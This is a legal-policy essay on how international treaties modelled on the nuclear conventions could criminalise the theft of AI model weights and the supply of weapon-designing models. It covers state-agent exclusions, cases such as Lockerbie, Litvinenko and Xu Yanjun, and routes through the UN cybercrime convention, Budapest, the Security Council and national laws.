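Unlike an ordinary model, one that someone has trained specifically to design weapons needs an explanation, as caesium in a garage does.

The British offence shows what a possession crime of this kind might look like. It applies to anything "made or adapted" for creating child abuse images, and the prosecution doesn't have to prove that the owner ever made such an image. According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the offence targets people who optimise ordinary models, for example by training them on abuse images, and sometimes sell the results. A general image model isn't made for that purpose even if someone can misuse it, so its developer should be safe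 from prosecution.

The method works for abuse images partly because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to build a tool for producing them, whereas biologists have many legitimate reasons to build tools that could also be misused. A model that predicts which changes make a virus more infectious could help a vaccine laboratory prepare for the next outbreak, or help someone cause it. A drug company needs software that recognises toxic molecules so that it can avoid them. Before releasing an open-weight model in 2025, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology to find out what an attacker could do with it, and a carelessly drafted possession offence would have made that safety test a crime.

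The weapons conventions deal with dual-use research by looking at purpose. The biological convention covers germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. Quantity is useful evidence because a vaccine laboratory rarely needs large amounts of anthrax. The number of copies of an AI model is not useful in the same way, since one copy is enough for either peaceful or hostile use. A prosecutor would have to use the training data, the maker's tests and his messages to show what he was trying to achieve.

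A treaty could protect researchers in three ways. It could require intent to build a weapon, as the misuse-of-devices articles require intent to commit a hacking offence. Those articles also have a saving clause confirming that authorised testing is lawful. The treaty could instead make possession itself a crime but let researchers prove a defence, as Britain does for some purposes. Or it could let governments authorise laboratories in advance. The British Act contains such a power, which the government says will allow organisations to test what image models can do.

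Requiring intent is the safest of these options for an international offence. A scientist shouldn't risk extradition because a foreign ministry has no system for authorising her work, or because she can't satisfy a foreign court that her purpose was innocent. But a person who collects weapons models and tells nobody why may escape conviction. States could still punish him under their own law, perhaps through a licensing system like the ones they use for dangerous pathogens.

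### When the supplier is an AI company

Criminal law can already treat a company as a supplier. "Any person" in section 842(p) includes companies, according to the Congressional Research Service. The British offence also applies to directors and managers who consent to or connive at the company's crime.

The companies whose chatbots helped the federal investigators would still not have committed an offence of knowing supply, because apparently nobody at any of them knew what the "customers" claimed to be planning. Whatever the model inferred from the conversation doesn't count as anyone's knowledge. On 3 December 2026 a coalition of American state and local prosecutors urged AI companies to adopt better safeguards to stop people from using their services to plan gun violence (ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*, 2026). An offence of knowing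 supply can't require such safeguards.

It would be a mistake for a treaty to make careless developers criminals too. The main offences in the nuclear treaties require at least an intentional act, and states disagree about how safe a model has to be. If a company could commit an extraditable offence because its filter missed a cleverly worded question, its engineers would have to worry about arrest in every country they visited. Fines and safety rules are a better way to deal with carelessness, and a government can revise them as the technology changes.

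Hosting companies need a separate rule, because customers upload models that the host has never examined. Under the British Act, a provider that stores a prohibited image generator for a customer is not liable if it didn't know what the file was and, once it found out, promptly removed it or blocked access to it. The same rule would work for a weapons model on a rented server.

An offence that requires knowledge gives an AI developer a reason not to read its users' conversations, since it then won't know what they are planning. American courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. One of Judge Gregory's objections in *Arthur* was that this approach might also cover a nervous professor. The rule could be narrower for AI companies. If a company's own monitoring flags a customer as planning a chemical attack, and the responsible manager decides not to open the alert, a court could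 treat the company as knowing what the alert contained.

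## What happens when the thief works for a government?

A treaty on AI weights modelled on the nuclear conventions could apply to many people who steal for governments, because those conventions exclude soldiers and few others. Enforcing it would be much harder, because a state that ordered a theft won't extradite the thief and its prosecutors are unlikely to charge him. The treaty would mostly work against government agents who travelled to a third country willing to arrest them.

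Developers are also least able to stop theft by governments. AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and developers lack governments' classified intelligence about threats. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes protecting weights from such attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security. An Anthropic security standard quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) was meant to stop most attackers, including state-sponsored hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic left protection against theft by "state-level adversaries" to a stricter standard that it expected to need later.

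### Who counts as a soldier?

Both nuclear treaties contain the same two exclusions, in Article 4(2) of the Nuclear Terrorism Convention and Article 2(4)(b) of the Amended Physical Protection Convention. One covers the activities of armed forces during an armed conflict, where the law of war governs them. The other covers what a state's military forces do as part of their official duties, even in peacetime, "inasmuch as they are governed by other rules of international law". UNODC traces this wording to the 1997 Terrorist Bombings Convention and finds similar clauses in later treaties, so the drafters of a treaty on weights would probably start from it.

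The peacetime exclusion matters more for theft, and its reach depends on who belongs to the "military forces of a State". Article 1(6) of the United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism* (2005) limits the term to a state's armed forces and certain people who support them. The state must organize, train and equip the forces under its own law, mainly for national defence or security, and the supporters must be under the forces' "formal command, control and responsibility". The Amended Physical Protection Convention does not define the term, though a court could borrow this definition.

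The table applies the definition to five people who might steal weights for a government in peacetime.

| Thief | Part of the military forces? | Would the treaty apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Officer in an army's hacking unit | Yes | Probably not |
| Officer in a civilian intelligence service | No, unless national law makes the service part of the armed forces | Yes |
| Contractor who hacks for the army | Only if he is under its formal command, control and responsibility | Usually |
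| Criminal hacker whom a ministry pays | No | Yes |
| Employee of the developer whom a foreign army has recruited | Almost certainly not | Yes |

The exclusion for military forces can cover one government hacker and not another who does the same job. Russia's GRU is a military intelligence agency, while China's Ministry of State Security is a civilian one. The US National Security Agency belongs to the Defense Department but employs many civilians. A government could even move its hackers into the armed forces to gain the exclusion, since its own law determines who belongs to them.

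However, a government must admit that the thief works for it to use the exclusion, and governments nearly always deny this kind of operation. If police in a third country arrested a hacker, he could hardly claim to be a soldier on official duty while his government denied any connection to him.

The words "governed by other rules of international law" create another difficulty. An exclusion with this wording covers an act that other rules govern, even if those rules prohibit it. It would therefore cover a missile strike on a data centre, which the UN Charter governs. Whether it would cover copying a file is less clear, because no general treaty regulates peacetime espionage. Britain has said since 2018 that no separate rule of sovereignty prohibits hacking into computers in another country, but France disagrees. The exclusion would thus cover a pilot who bombed the servers but might not cover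 an army hacker who copied the weights.

A lawyer defending a member of the armed forces accused of theft could cite the preamble of the Nuclear Terrorism Convention, which notes that rules outside the convention govern the activities of military forces and does not distinguish between activities. According to the United Nations record, the 1998 draft contained the same sentence, so it was not a late compromise. The Amended Physical Protection Convention has no such sentence. A treaty on AI weights should say expressly whether copying them counts as a military activity.

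Both treaties state that the exclusions don't make unlawful acts lawful or prevent prosecution under other laws. A country that caught an army hacker could still try him under its own hacking law or extradite him under an ordinary extradition treaty, but it wouldn't have a duty to do either.

A different exclusion could do more damage if drafters copied it without thinking. Article 2(5) of the Amended Physical Protection Convention (Centre for International Law text) excludes military nuclear material. Plutonium is normally in either a civilian stock or a military one, but a single set of weights can serve civilian and military users at once. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If a treaty on weights excluded every model that an army uses, it might not protect the leading American models. The treaty could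 instead exclude only copies held on military networks.

### When a state has to prosecute its own agent

An official who isn't a soldier can commit a treaty offence like anyone else. In Ukraine's case against Russia, the International Court of Justice considered the terrorist financing convention, which makes it an offence for "any person" to finance terrorism. The Court held that this phrase includes state agents (*Summary of the Judgment of 8 November 2019*). It also held that the convention doesn't cover financing by a state itself, so an official's offence doesn't automatically put the state in breach. But the state must still help to prevent and suppress the offence, whoever commits it. The *Dissenting opinion of Vice-President Xue* argues that "any person" had to be read within the framework the parties had accepted, which left out financing by states.

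If courts applied the majority's reasoning to weights, a government would not breach the treaty merely because its intelligence officer had stolen a model. It would breach the treaty if it then refused both to extradite him and to submit his case to prosecutors, but it could submit the case and make sure that nothing came of it.

That problem was central to the Lockerbie dispute. A bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie on 21 December 1988 and killed 270 people. In November 1991, American and Scottish prosecutors charged two Libyans, Abdelbaset al-Megrahi and Lamin Khalifah Fhimah, whom they described as Libyan intelligence agents. Libya, Britain and the United States were parties to the 1971 Montreal Convention on attacks against civil aircraft, which requires states to extradite or prosecute suspects.

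Libya replied that it was complying with the convention. Its law did not allow it to extradite its own citizens, so it had opened an investigation and asked for the British and American evidence. The two governments refused to share the evidence and demanded the suspects, because they did not trust a state they accused of organising the bombing to try them. Libya had a good case on the wording of the convention, which let it choose prosecution and didn't say that a state loses that choice when it is under suspicion.

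Libya sued both countries at the International Court of Justice in March 1992. On 31 March, three days after the hearings on Libya's request for urgent protection, the UN Security Council ordered Libya to comply and imposed sanctions. The Court then rejected the request by eleven votes to five, because duties under the UN Charter override those in other treaties. It never decided whether Libya had complied with the Montreal Convention. Libya surrendered the two men in April 1999 for trial by Scottish judges sitting in the Netherlands. The judges convicted Megrahi in 2001 and acquitted Fhimah.

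Seven years of sanctions against Libya achieved what the duty to extradite or prosecute had not. The sanctions were possible because no permanent member of the Security Council vetoed them. The states most capable of stealing a frontier model are among China, Russia and the United States. All three have a veto, so none could expect the Council to sanction it as it sanctioned Libya.

The killing of Alexander Litvinenko involved one of those states. Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer who had become a British citizen, drank tea containing polonium-210 at a London hotel on 1 November 2006 and died three weeks later. In May 2007 British prosecutors decided to charge Andrei Lugovoi, a Russian businessman and former security officer, with murder. Russia refused to extradite him because its constitution forbids extraditing its citizens. It offered to consider trying him in Russia if Britain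 sent its evidence, but Britain didn't trust the Russian courts to be impartial. Each country expelled four of the other's diplomats, and that December Lugovoi won a seat in the Russian parliament.

The Nuclear Terrorism Convention entered into force eight months too late to apply. According to NTI, Russia ratified it in January 2007, but Britain did not until September 2009.

If the convention had already bound both countries, using polonium-210, a radioactive material, to kill would have been an offence under Article 2(1)(b). The military exclusion would almost certainly not have applied, because Lugovoi was a civilian and Russia denied any involvement. Russia could still have refused to extradite him, as long as it submitted the case to its own prosecutors, who had opened an investigation in December 2006. Britain would have gained a treaty right to assistance with evidence and perhaps,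 if neither country had opted out, a route to the International Court of Justice.

In 2016 a British public inquiry found that Lugovoi and another man, Dmitry Kovtun, had poisoned Litvinenko, probably under the direction of Russia's security service, the FSB, and probably with President Putin's approval. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the killing and for failing to investigate it properly. Russia rejected the findings, and neither man ever stood trial. Under a treaty on AI weights, a court or an inquiry might likewise identify the state behind a theft while the thief stays in their own country and avoids trial.

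### An arrest in Brussels

The United States gained custody of Xu Yanjun, an officer in the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security, because he travelled to Europe. Xu recruited experts from aviation companies, often by inviting them to China to give talks. One was an engineer at GE Aviation in Ohio, which made jet engine fan blades from composite materials that competitors wanted to copy. The FBI found out and, with GE's help, had the engineer agree to meet Xu in Europe. Belgian police arrested Xu on 1 April 2018, and in October he became the first Chinese intelligence officer any country had extradited to the United States.

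An American jury convicted him in 2021 of conspiring and attempting to steal trade secrets and commit economic espionage. A judge sentenced him to 20 years in 2022, but the United States returned him to China in a prisoner exchange in November 2024.

Belgium already had an extradition treaty and a good relationship with the United States, so it didn't need a suppression convention to arrest and extradite Xu. A treaty on weights would be more useful in a country without either. Its government might be reluctant to anger China or the United States by arresting one of their officers on its own initiative, but it could point to a legal duty under the treaty. The military exclusion would not have released that government from the duty in Xu's case, because he worked for a civilian ministry, but it might have if he had belonged to Chinese military intelligence.

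His early return weakens the example a little. The nuclear treaties don't restrict pardons or prisoner exchanges, so a state can negotiate for its agent's release even after the courts have convicted him. He still spent six and a half years in custody, which is a serious penalty for an officer who had expected to spend a few days in Brussels.

### A company that nobody could arrest

Governments can also acquire secrets through companies they own. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes *United States v. Pangang Group* as the first prosecution of a Chinese state-owned enterprise under the economic espionage law. Prosecutors alleged that Pangang and three subsidiaries wanted DuPont's method of making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. They said Walter Liew, an engineer in California, recruited DuPont employees to steal the method and sold it to the companies under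 contracts worth about $28 million between 1998 and 2011.

A court sentenced Liew to 15 years in prison in 2014. The companies were much harder to bring to court. For years they argued that prosecutors had not properly delivered the summonses, and judges repeatedly agreed. Those rulings helped prompt a change to the federal rules in 2016. Courthouse News reported that the companies also claimed immunity, arguing that they had acted at the behest of the Chinese state.

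Appeals courts rejected the immunity claims in 2021 and 2025. The espionage law covers any entity that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. The federal statute on foreign states limits immunity to companies in which the government directly owns a majority stake. A separate claim based on judge-made law failed because the companies hadn't shown that they did the work of a government agency. A company can therefore be charged with espionage because of its government ties and still not qualify for immunity. An AI company under a foreign government's control might be in the same position if it commissioned a theft of weights.

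The trial finally opened on 7 July 2026. Six days later the Justice Department dropped the case permanently, without giving a reason. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ’s Midtrial Dismissal of Economic Espionage* (2026) quotes one of the firm's lawyers, who thought it "highly unusual" for the government to drop a case that had reached a jury. He also commented on the government's late disclosure, which may help explain the dismissal.

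Such companies can be convicted, though not every prosecution succeeds. In November 2026 an American court found the telecommunications company Huawei guilty of stealing trade secrets but cleared it of operating as a criminal organisation, according to Cedar News' *Huawei er kendt skyldig i at stjæle forretningshemmeligheder fra USA* (2026). The Star's *Chinese chip maker cleared in US criminal case* (2024) reports that a judge acquitted the Chinese chip maker Fujian Jinhua of economic espionage, more than five years after the US government had blacklisted it.

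A treaty modeled on the nuclear conventions would add little against companies, because a company cannot be detained or extradited. It would be more useful against a middleman like Liew. If he had fled abroad, the treaty would have required the country he reached to extradite or prosecute him, whoever his customer was.

### Sabotage of AI data centres

Some drafters might want to go beyond theft and copy the offence of attacking a nuclear facility from Article 7(1)(e) of the Amended Physical Protection Convention. The treaty would then conflict with mutual assured AI malfunction, the standoff in which great powers deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues list methods of sabotage ranging from secret tampering to missile strikes.

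Suppose the new offence covered anyone who attacks an AI data centre and intentionally causes, or knows the attack is likely to cause, death, serious injury or substantial damage to property. The table shows how the offence would apply to the main methods of sabotage if it had the same exclusions as the nuclear treaties.

| Method | Is the harm serious enough? | If a state's military forces do it | If civilian agents or recruited insiders do it |
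|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly spoiling a training run | Doubtful, because lost work may not be damage to property | Excluded | Probably no offence |
| Making large numbers of chips fail | Yes, if the damage is substantial | Excluded | Offence |
| Disabling the cooling or a nearby power plant | Usually | Excluded | Offence |
| Striking the building with missiles | Yes | Excluded | Offence |

The original nuclear offence is even narrower, because it covers only harm from radiation. Stuxnet, the computer worm that Hendrycks and his co-authors cite as a model, damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant by changing their speed. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. Even without a military exclusion, the attack would probably not have been an offence under Article 7(1)(e), because the damage was mechanical.

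The offence would therefore exempt military sabotage but apply to the insiders whom the paper expects states to recruit or extort. This may be consistent, since states have long punished traitors and saboteurs while employing their own. But a government that relied on its civilian intelligence service for sabotage would want a wider exclusion, which would be bad for everyone else. Hendrycks and his co-authors put the theft of weights on the same rung of their escalation ladder as secret attacks on training runs, so an exclusion that protected the saboteurs could easily protect the thieves as well.

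The exclusions also don't authorise anything. Under Article 2(4)(c) of the Amended Physical Protection Convention, nothing in the treaty permits the use or threat of force against civilian nuclear facilities. If drafters copied that provision into a treaty on AI weights, a government that threatened to bomb a data centre could not cite the treaty in its defence, nor could its rival cite it as a prohibition, so deterrence would continue much as before.

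A treaty on weights would do better to leave sabotage out. The Terrorist Bombings Convention probably already covers many bombings of large data centres by private actors, and a new sabotage offence would start an argument about sabotage by states that isn't necessary for criminalizing theft.

### Are the exclusions worth their price?

Critics can reasonably say that a treaty against theft achieves little if it exempts some of the most capable thieves. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that no developer can keep out a superpower, the treaty would not cover the thefts that developers are least able to prevent. The exclusion also looks unfair. A hacker who copies a model to start a company could face extradition from anywhere, while an army officer who copies the same model to design weapons would commit no treaty offence.

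One argument for exempting military forces from the nuclear treaty is that governments would not have accepted it otherwise. NTI identifies Article 4, which contains the exemption, as the main cause of the delay in adopting the treaty. Many states without nuclear weapons feared that the exemption would imply that using such weapons was legal. They agreed only after the drafters added a paragraph stating that the treaty doesn't address whether such use is legal. The General Assembly then adopted the treaty unanimously.

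States still disagree about how far the UN's unfinished general convention against terrorism should cover violence by states and by movements fighting for self-determination, according to NYU Law's *Defining Terrorism in International Law*. This only partly supports defenders of the military exclusion, because an exclusion makes agreement possible when states can agree on whom it covers. The draft has military exclusions too, and their scope is among the things in dispute.

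Removing the exclusions would also catch very few extra thieves. In 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking American companies. No treaty exclusion blocked the charges, but none of the five appears to have stood trial, because they stayed in China. Removing the exclusions would change the outcome only if an army hacker travelled to a country that would arrest him because of the treaty.

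The thieves who remain covered include the contractors, brokers and insiders that governments buy from when they lack skilled hackers of their own. Even China, which has such hackers, paid an engineer in California for a pigment recipe, according to prosecutors. A treaty could make those people easier to arrest and more expensive to hire. It would do little against a superpower's own intelligence agencies, so developers would still have to rely on security to keep them out.

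The exclusions are therefore worth keeping in a narrower form. A treaty on weights could exempt a suspect only if his government confirmed in writing, within a fixed period after his arrest, that he belonged to its armed forces and had acted on its orders. Few governments would confirm this about a theft they had denied, and any that did would provide evidence for sanctions against themselves.

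## How could states adopt such offences, and would they?

States have at least six ways to get many countries to criminalize stealing AI weights or supplying an AI model to someone building a weapon. Only one, a protocol to the UN Convention against Cybercrime, is already under way, and it is a poor fit. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, opposes it, and Russia, which has pushed hardest for it, mainly wants it to cover other offences. Matching national laws would probably come sooner than any treaty.

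The times in the table are rough estimates based on earlier treaties and resolutions.

| Route | What it needs | Who would be bound | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone UN convention | A General Assembly mandate, an agreed text, ratifications | States that ratify | 7 to 15 years |
| Protocol to the UN Convention against Cybercrime | 60 parties to the convention, consensus or a two-thirds vote, ratifications | Parties to the convention that also join the protocol | Early 2030s at best |
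| Protocol to the Budapest Convention | Agreement in the Council of Europe, ratifications | Parties to that convention that also join the protocol | 3 to 9 years |
| Security Council resolution | Nine of fifteen votes and no veto | Every UN member | Weeks or months, once the permanent members agree |
| Pact among states that host frontier developers | Agreement among a few governments | Those governments | 1 to 3 years, if they want it |
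| Matching national laws | A separate act in each country | No state, internationally | 1 to 3 years per country |

### How a UN protocol would become law

A supplementary protocol is a separate treaty attached to an existing one, and it binds only the states that join it. The existing treaty here, the UN cybercrime convention, is not yet in force. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries had signed it by early December 2026, including Australia, Britain, Canada and two-thirds of the EU's members. The United States had not signed. Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified, all between February and April. Signature closes on 31 December, but states can join afterwards.

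The text published by the Council of the European Union sets out what has to happen before a protocol can bind anyone:

1. Forty states ratify the convention, which enters into force 90 days after the fortieth does so.
2. Within a year, the UN Secretary-General convenes the Conference of the States Parties.
3. Once the convention has at least 60 parties, the Conference may consider a protocol for adoption. It must try to reach consensus, but as a last resort two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the text.
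4. States that have joined the convention decide whether to join the protocol as well.

Amending the convention itself would take even longer, because no state may propose an amendment until five years after entry into force.

The UN convention against organized crime, which also needed 40 ratifications, entered into force two years and nine months after its signing ceremony in December 2000. At that pace, the cybercrime convention would enter into force in about August 2028, and it would then still need 20 more parties before the Conference could consider a protocol.

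The voting rule gives governments that distrust the convention a reason to ratify it, because if they stay out, they have no vote on what other states add to it. If 60 parties voted, 21 could block a protocol. Two-thirds of the EU's members (18 states) plus Australia, Britain and Canada would be exactly enough, but none of them has ratified yet.

Enforcement already looks weak. Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have opted out of the clause that lets one party take another to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Other states therefore could not use the convention to sue them as Belgium sued Senegal.

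### The failed talks and the Vienna session

The committee that wrote the convention met in Vienna from 26 to 30 January 2026 but failed to agree on rules of procedure for the Conference, because states could not settle how far companies, charities and academics may take part. Ian Tennant, of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, reports that Russia and the African Group led the opposition to open participation, while the EU, Japan, Colombia and others supported it. On the last day the African Group rejected the chair's final compromise.

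Money was short too. The budget could not cover a full week of interpretation, so Vietnam paid the difference.

This dispute matters for weights because private companies hold most of them. Diplomats who want to define a usable partial copy, or decide what evidence a prosecutor needs, would have to ask engineers at those companies. If outsiders can't attend the working groups where states discuss these details, the wording will probably be worse.

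The committee meets again in Vienna from 18 to 29 January 2027, and sources disagree about what that session is for. The UN's calendar, *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*, lists it as the first session "to negotiate a draft protocol". Grigory Lukyantsev, a Russian Foreign Ministry official, also says that negotiations will begin there, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. Propp writes that states will meet only to consider negotiating, and the title of the Council of the EU's *Presidency note for the possible Protocol to the UN Convention against Cybercrime* (2026) likewise describes the protocol only as "possible". Tennant expected any discussion of protocols to wait until the rules of procedure were finished.

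The calendar's wording is closest to the formal position. According to UNODC, the General Assembly has mandated the committee to negotiate a draft protocol covering, among other things, additional offences "as appropriate". The committee therefore doesn't need a new decision to start negotiating. But the phrase "as appropriate" doesn't commit it to any particular offence, and a state that opposes a protocol altogether can spend the two weeks arguing about whether one is needed. The choice of words is also partly tactical, since a government that calls the session a negotiation partly concedes that there will be a protocol.

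### What Russia and China want to add

The protocol is Russia's second attempt at a treaty that covers terrorism and extremism. Russia announced its own draft convention in 2016, published a text in 2017, and won a General Assembly vote in 2019 to start negotiations. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* describes how it ended up with a treaty about hacking and fraud instead. At the committee's final session in 2024, the Russian Federation (2024) complained that the text left out the most dangerous crimes committed with computers, starting with terrorist and extremist ones.

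Russia presented a draft protocol in June 2026. According to Lukyantsev, it would cover terrorism, extremism, mass unrest, trafficking in people, arms and drugs, the "rehabilitation of Nazism", the justification of genocide, and the use of AI for unlawful purposes. Anjum and Abdalla add that the draft has a catch-all clause for other intentional unlawful acts that cause substantial harm through computer systems. In July Sergei Plokhov, an official in the Prosecutor General's Office, also called for definitions relating to AI, RAPSI reported.

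Critics reasonably fear that these offences would turn a treaty on hacking into one on speech. In 2021 a Moscow court declared the organisations of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny extremist, which exposed people who worked with them to prosecution. A state that joined a protocol with an extremism offence might have to help Russia collect evidence against such people. The AI offence has the same problem, because national law defines which purposes are unlawful. Someone who used a chatbot to write a leaflet that a court later called extremist might be guilty of this offence.

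States that didn't join the protocol would have none of these obligations to Russia. But the critics are also concerned about the existing convention. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Submission to the European Union’s call for evidence* (2026), from a coalition of technology companies, investors, academics and civil society groups, warns that the convention could already inspire national laws that harm human rights. The coalition wants the negotiators to use any protocol to strengthen safeguards, and to settle first who may attend the Conference.

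China submitted its own proposal in August. Anjum and Abdalla report that it includes offences involving terrorism, extortion, online gambling and intellectual property, and would make it a crime to deliberately spread false information using AI. If the intellectual property clause extended to trade secrets, it could cover stolen weights, so China might not object in principle to making the theft of weights an offence.

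Another part of the Chinese proposal could make companies that provide technical support or payment services liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. A cloud company could then be guilty for carelessly overlooking a stolen model on its servers. A theft offence that requires knowledge would be much more lenient towards that company.

### Objections from Washington, Brussels and London

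The United States has taken the firmest position. The US delegate told the UN crime commission on 4 June 2026 that Washington "sees no case for a protocol" and would reject any wider definition of cybercrime that served authoritarian agendas, according to the United Nations' *CCPCJ35* (2026), an automatic transcript. The United States was still reviewing the convention itself. In a written submission, it argued that states should first decide whether they need a protocol, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*.

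The United States would be the most natural sponsor of a weights offence, but it has not joined the convention. It can speak in the committee, where every UN member has a seat. Unless it joins, though, it can't vote on a protocol in the Conference or become a party to one, and other states would have no duty under the protocol to send it a suspect.

The EU and Britain have been more open to new offences. The EU and its member states want evidence of a gap before they add any, and would accept only clearly defined offences that are specific to computers. Britain asks whether the convention is insufficient, and then whether other international agreements leave a real gap. Norway opposes new offences where the use of computers doesn't materially change the conduct. Anjum and Abdalla describe these positions and favour this kind of restraint.

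A narrow offence of copying and keeping stolen weights would probably pass all of these tests. Neither cybercrime convention clearly covers an employee who copies a file they are authorized to open, or a buyer who receives the copy. The crime is also specific to computers, because a model's weights can contain a trillion numbers, too many to steal on paper.

An offence of using AI to build a weapon would fail at least Norway's test, because the weapon would be just as deadly if its maker had learned from a textbook. An offence of knowingly supplying a model is harder to judge. The supplier's conduct does depend on computers, but Britain would surely point out that Resolution 1540 already requires states to outlaw assistance.

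The convention allows "one or more protocols", so a group of governments could propose a short one on stolen weights and leave out the rest of Russia's list. They would still need consensus or two-thirds of the votes to adopt it. In return for their support, Russia and China could ask for backing for the offences they want. Brazil, Nigeria and Ecuador broadly favour a protocol but may care more about other crimes. As of December 2026, no state appears to have proposed a protocol on stolen weights.

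### A new convention, or Budapest again

A stand-alone convention would let the drafters start fresh, and the United States could join it without joining the cybercrime convention. But it would be slow. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention took seven years from first draft to adoption, and the cybercrime convention took about as long from Russia's 2017 text, even with a determined sponsor.

A treaty on crimes against humanity is taking even longer. The International Law Commission began work on it in 2014 and finished its draft articles in 2019, but the General Assembly's legal committee agreed to start negotiating a convention only in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee, Upholding Tradition of Consensus in Historic Meeting, Approves Text*. The negotiating conference will meet in 2028 and 2029. In *Hope* (October 2026), Sadat and Radhakrishnan still thought supporters would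 have to redouble their efforts to get a strong text. Progress has been this slow even though few governments dispute that crimes against humanity should be punishable, so a convention on AI weights is unlikely to be easier to negotiate.

The parties to the Budapest Convention, which include the United States, Britain, France, Canada and Japan, have already used a protocol to add offences that some of them could not accept. The first protocol, on racist and xenophobic acts online, opened for signature in January 2003 and took effect in March 2006. The United States never joined it because of the First Amendment, but stayed in the convention. The parties could add offences involving AI weights through a similar optional protocol, which the United States would have far less reason to stay out of.

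The second protocol is a less encouraging precedent. States began negotiating it in 2017 and opened it for signature in May 2022. In spring 2026, Costa Rica became only the fourth state to ratify it, according to the Council of Europe's *Cybercrime@CoE Update* (2026), leaving it one ratification short of the number needed to enter into force. The parties discussed AI when they met in June, according to the Council of Europe's *Ukraine strengthens international cooperation on AI, cybercrime investigation and electronic evidence*, but that is still far from creating a new offence.

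Budapest's larger weakness is its membership. China, India and Russia are outside it, and a thief who wanted a safe haven would know that.

### The Security Council

The UN Security Council can quickly oblige every member state to pass a criminal law, without needing states to ratify its resolution. In September 2014 it required states to criminalize travel abroad for terrorism. It adopted Resolution 1540, on weapons of mass destruction, about seven months after President George W. Bush called for such a resolution.

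The permanent members supported Resolution 1540 partly because it targeted non-state actors and did not restrict their own arsenals. A resolution on supplying AI models to weapon builders could follow the same pattern. It might do little more than state that "assistance" in Resolution 1540 includes providing a model, and add a duty to extradite or prosecute, which Resolution 1540 lacks.

Stolen weights would be harder to cover with a Security Council resolution. The Council makes binding rules of this kind when it finds a threat to international peace, and a theft by someone who wants to start a company isn't obviously such a threat. A resolution limited to theft for terrorist purposes would miss the most likely cases.

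American policy is another obstacle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. A resolution on criminal law wouldn't do that, but the United States, China and Russia would all have to be persuaded. Countries outside the Council may also resent a law that fifteen governments wrote for everyone.

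### A small pact, or no treaty at all

Few countries host a frontier AI developer, so those few could agree among themselves. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began this way in 1975, a year after India tested a nuclear device, when seven governments met in London to coordinate their export rules without a treaty. Dozens of governments now take part.

A pact would protect model weights where they are developed, because the host states could require developers to guard them and could punish employees who take them. It would do little about thieves who flee abroad. The United States already has extradition treaties with allies such as Britain, France and Canada, but it has none with China, so China would have to promise to prosecute people who stole American models and fled there. Even then, a thief could flee to a country that had not joined the pact.

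Matching national laws would make it easier to extradite suspects who flee abroad, even without a new treaty. Most modern extradition treaties cover any act that both states punish severely enough. If Britain and France each made it a crime to copy weights without authority, their existing treaties with the United States could cover it. Some older treaties, such as the one between the United States and Brazil, cover only the offences they list, so they might need amending. Matching laws would not create a duty to extradite or prosecute, so each country could still let a suspect go.

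The effort against money laundering shows that peer pressure among governments can partly replace a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, tells governments which acts to criminalize and publishes lists of countries that fall short. Banks treat customers from the listed countries with more suspicion, which gives those countries a strong incentive to change their laws. Governments that control the supply of AI chips might similarly use access to chips to press other countries to adopt new offences, but they have other uses for that leverage.

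Britain could start promoting such offences in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. That list does not include criminal offences, but a sentence asking members to criminalize the theft of dangerous models would fit easily into the compact. The G20's members include the United States, China, Russia and the EU, and they might be more willing to sign because the compact would not be binding.

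### What the AI treaty drafts offer

The treaties that AI researchers have drafted contain little criminal law that states could borrow. MIRI's draft (ifanyonebuildsit.com) comes closest, as it suggests extending crimes against humanity to cover researchers who pursue superintelligence. Criminalizing that research would be far more ambitious than criminalizing theft, and most governments would first have to accept that the research should stop.

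In 2025 Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would require developers that use more than a set amount of computing power to let auditors examine their models, governance and information security. A network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risk was unacceptable. The security audits might prevent some thefts, which is also the aim of the protection duties in the nuclear treaties, but the proposal leaves the prosecution of thieves to national law.

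A framework convention would begin with general commitments and leave the details to later protocols. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed one on global AI challenges in 2024. A protocol on theft could follow, but states would have to negotiate the framework first. The Council of Europe already has a framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, creates no crimes, and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security.

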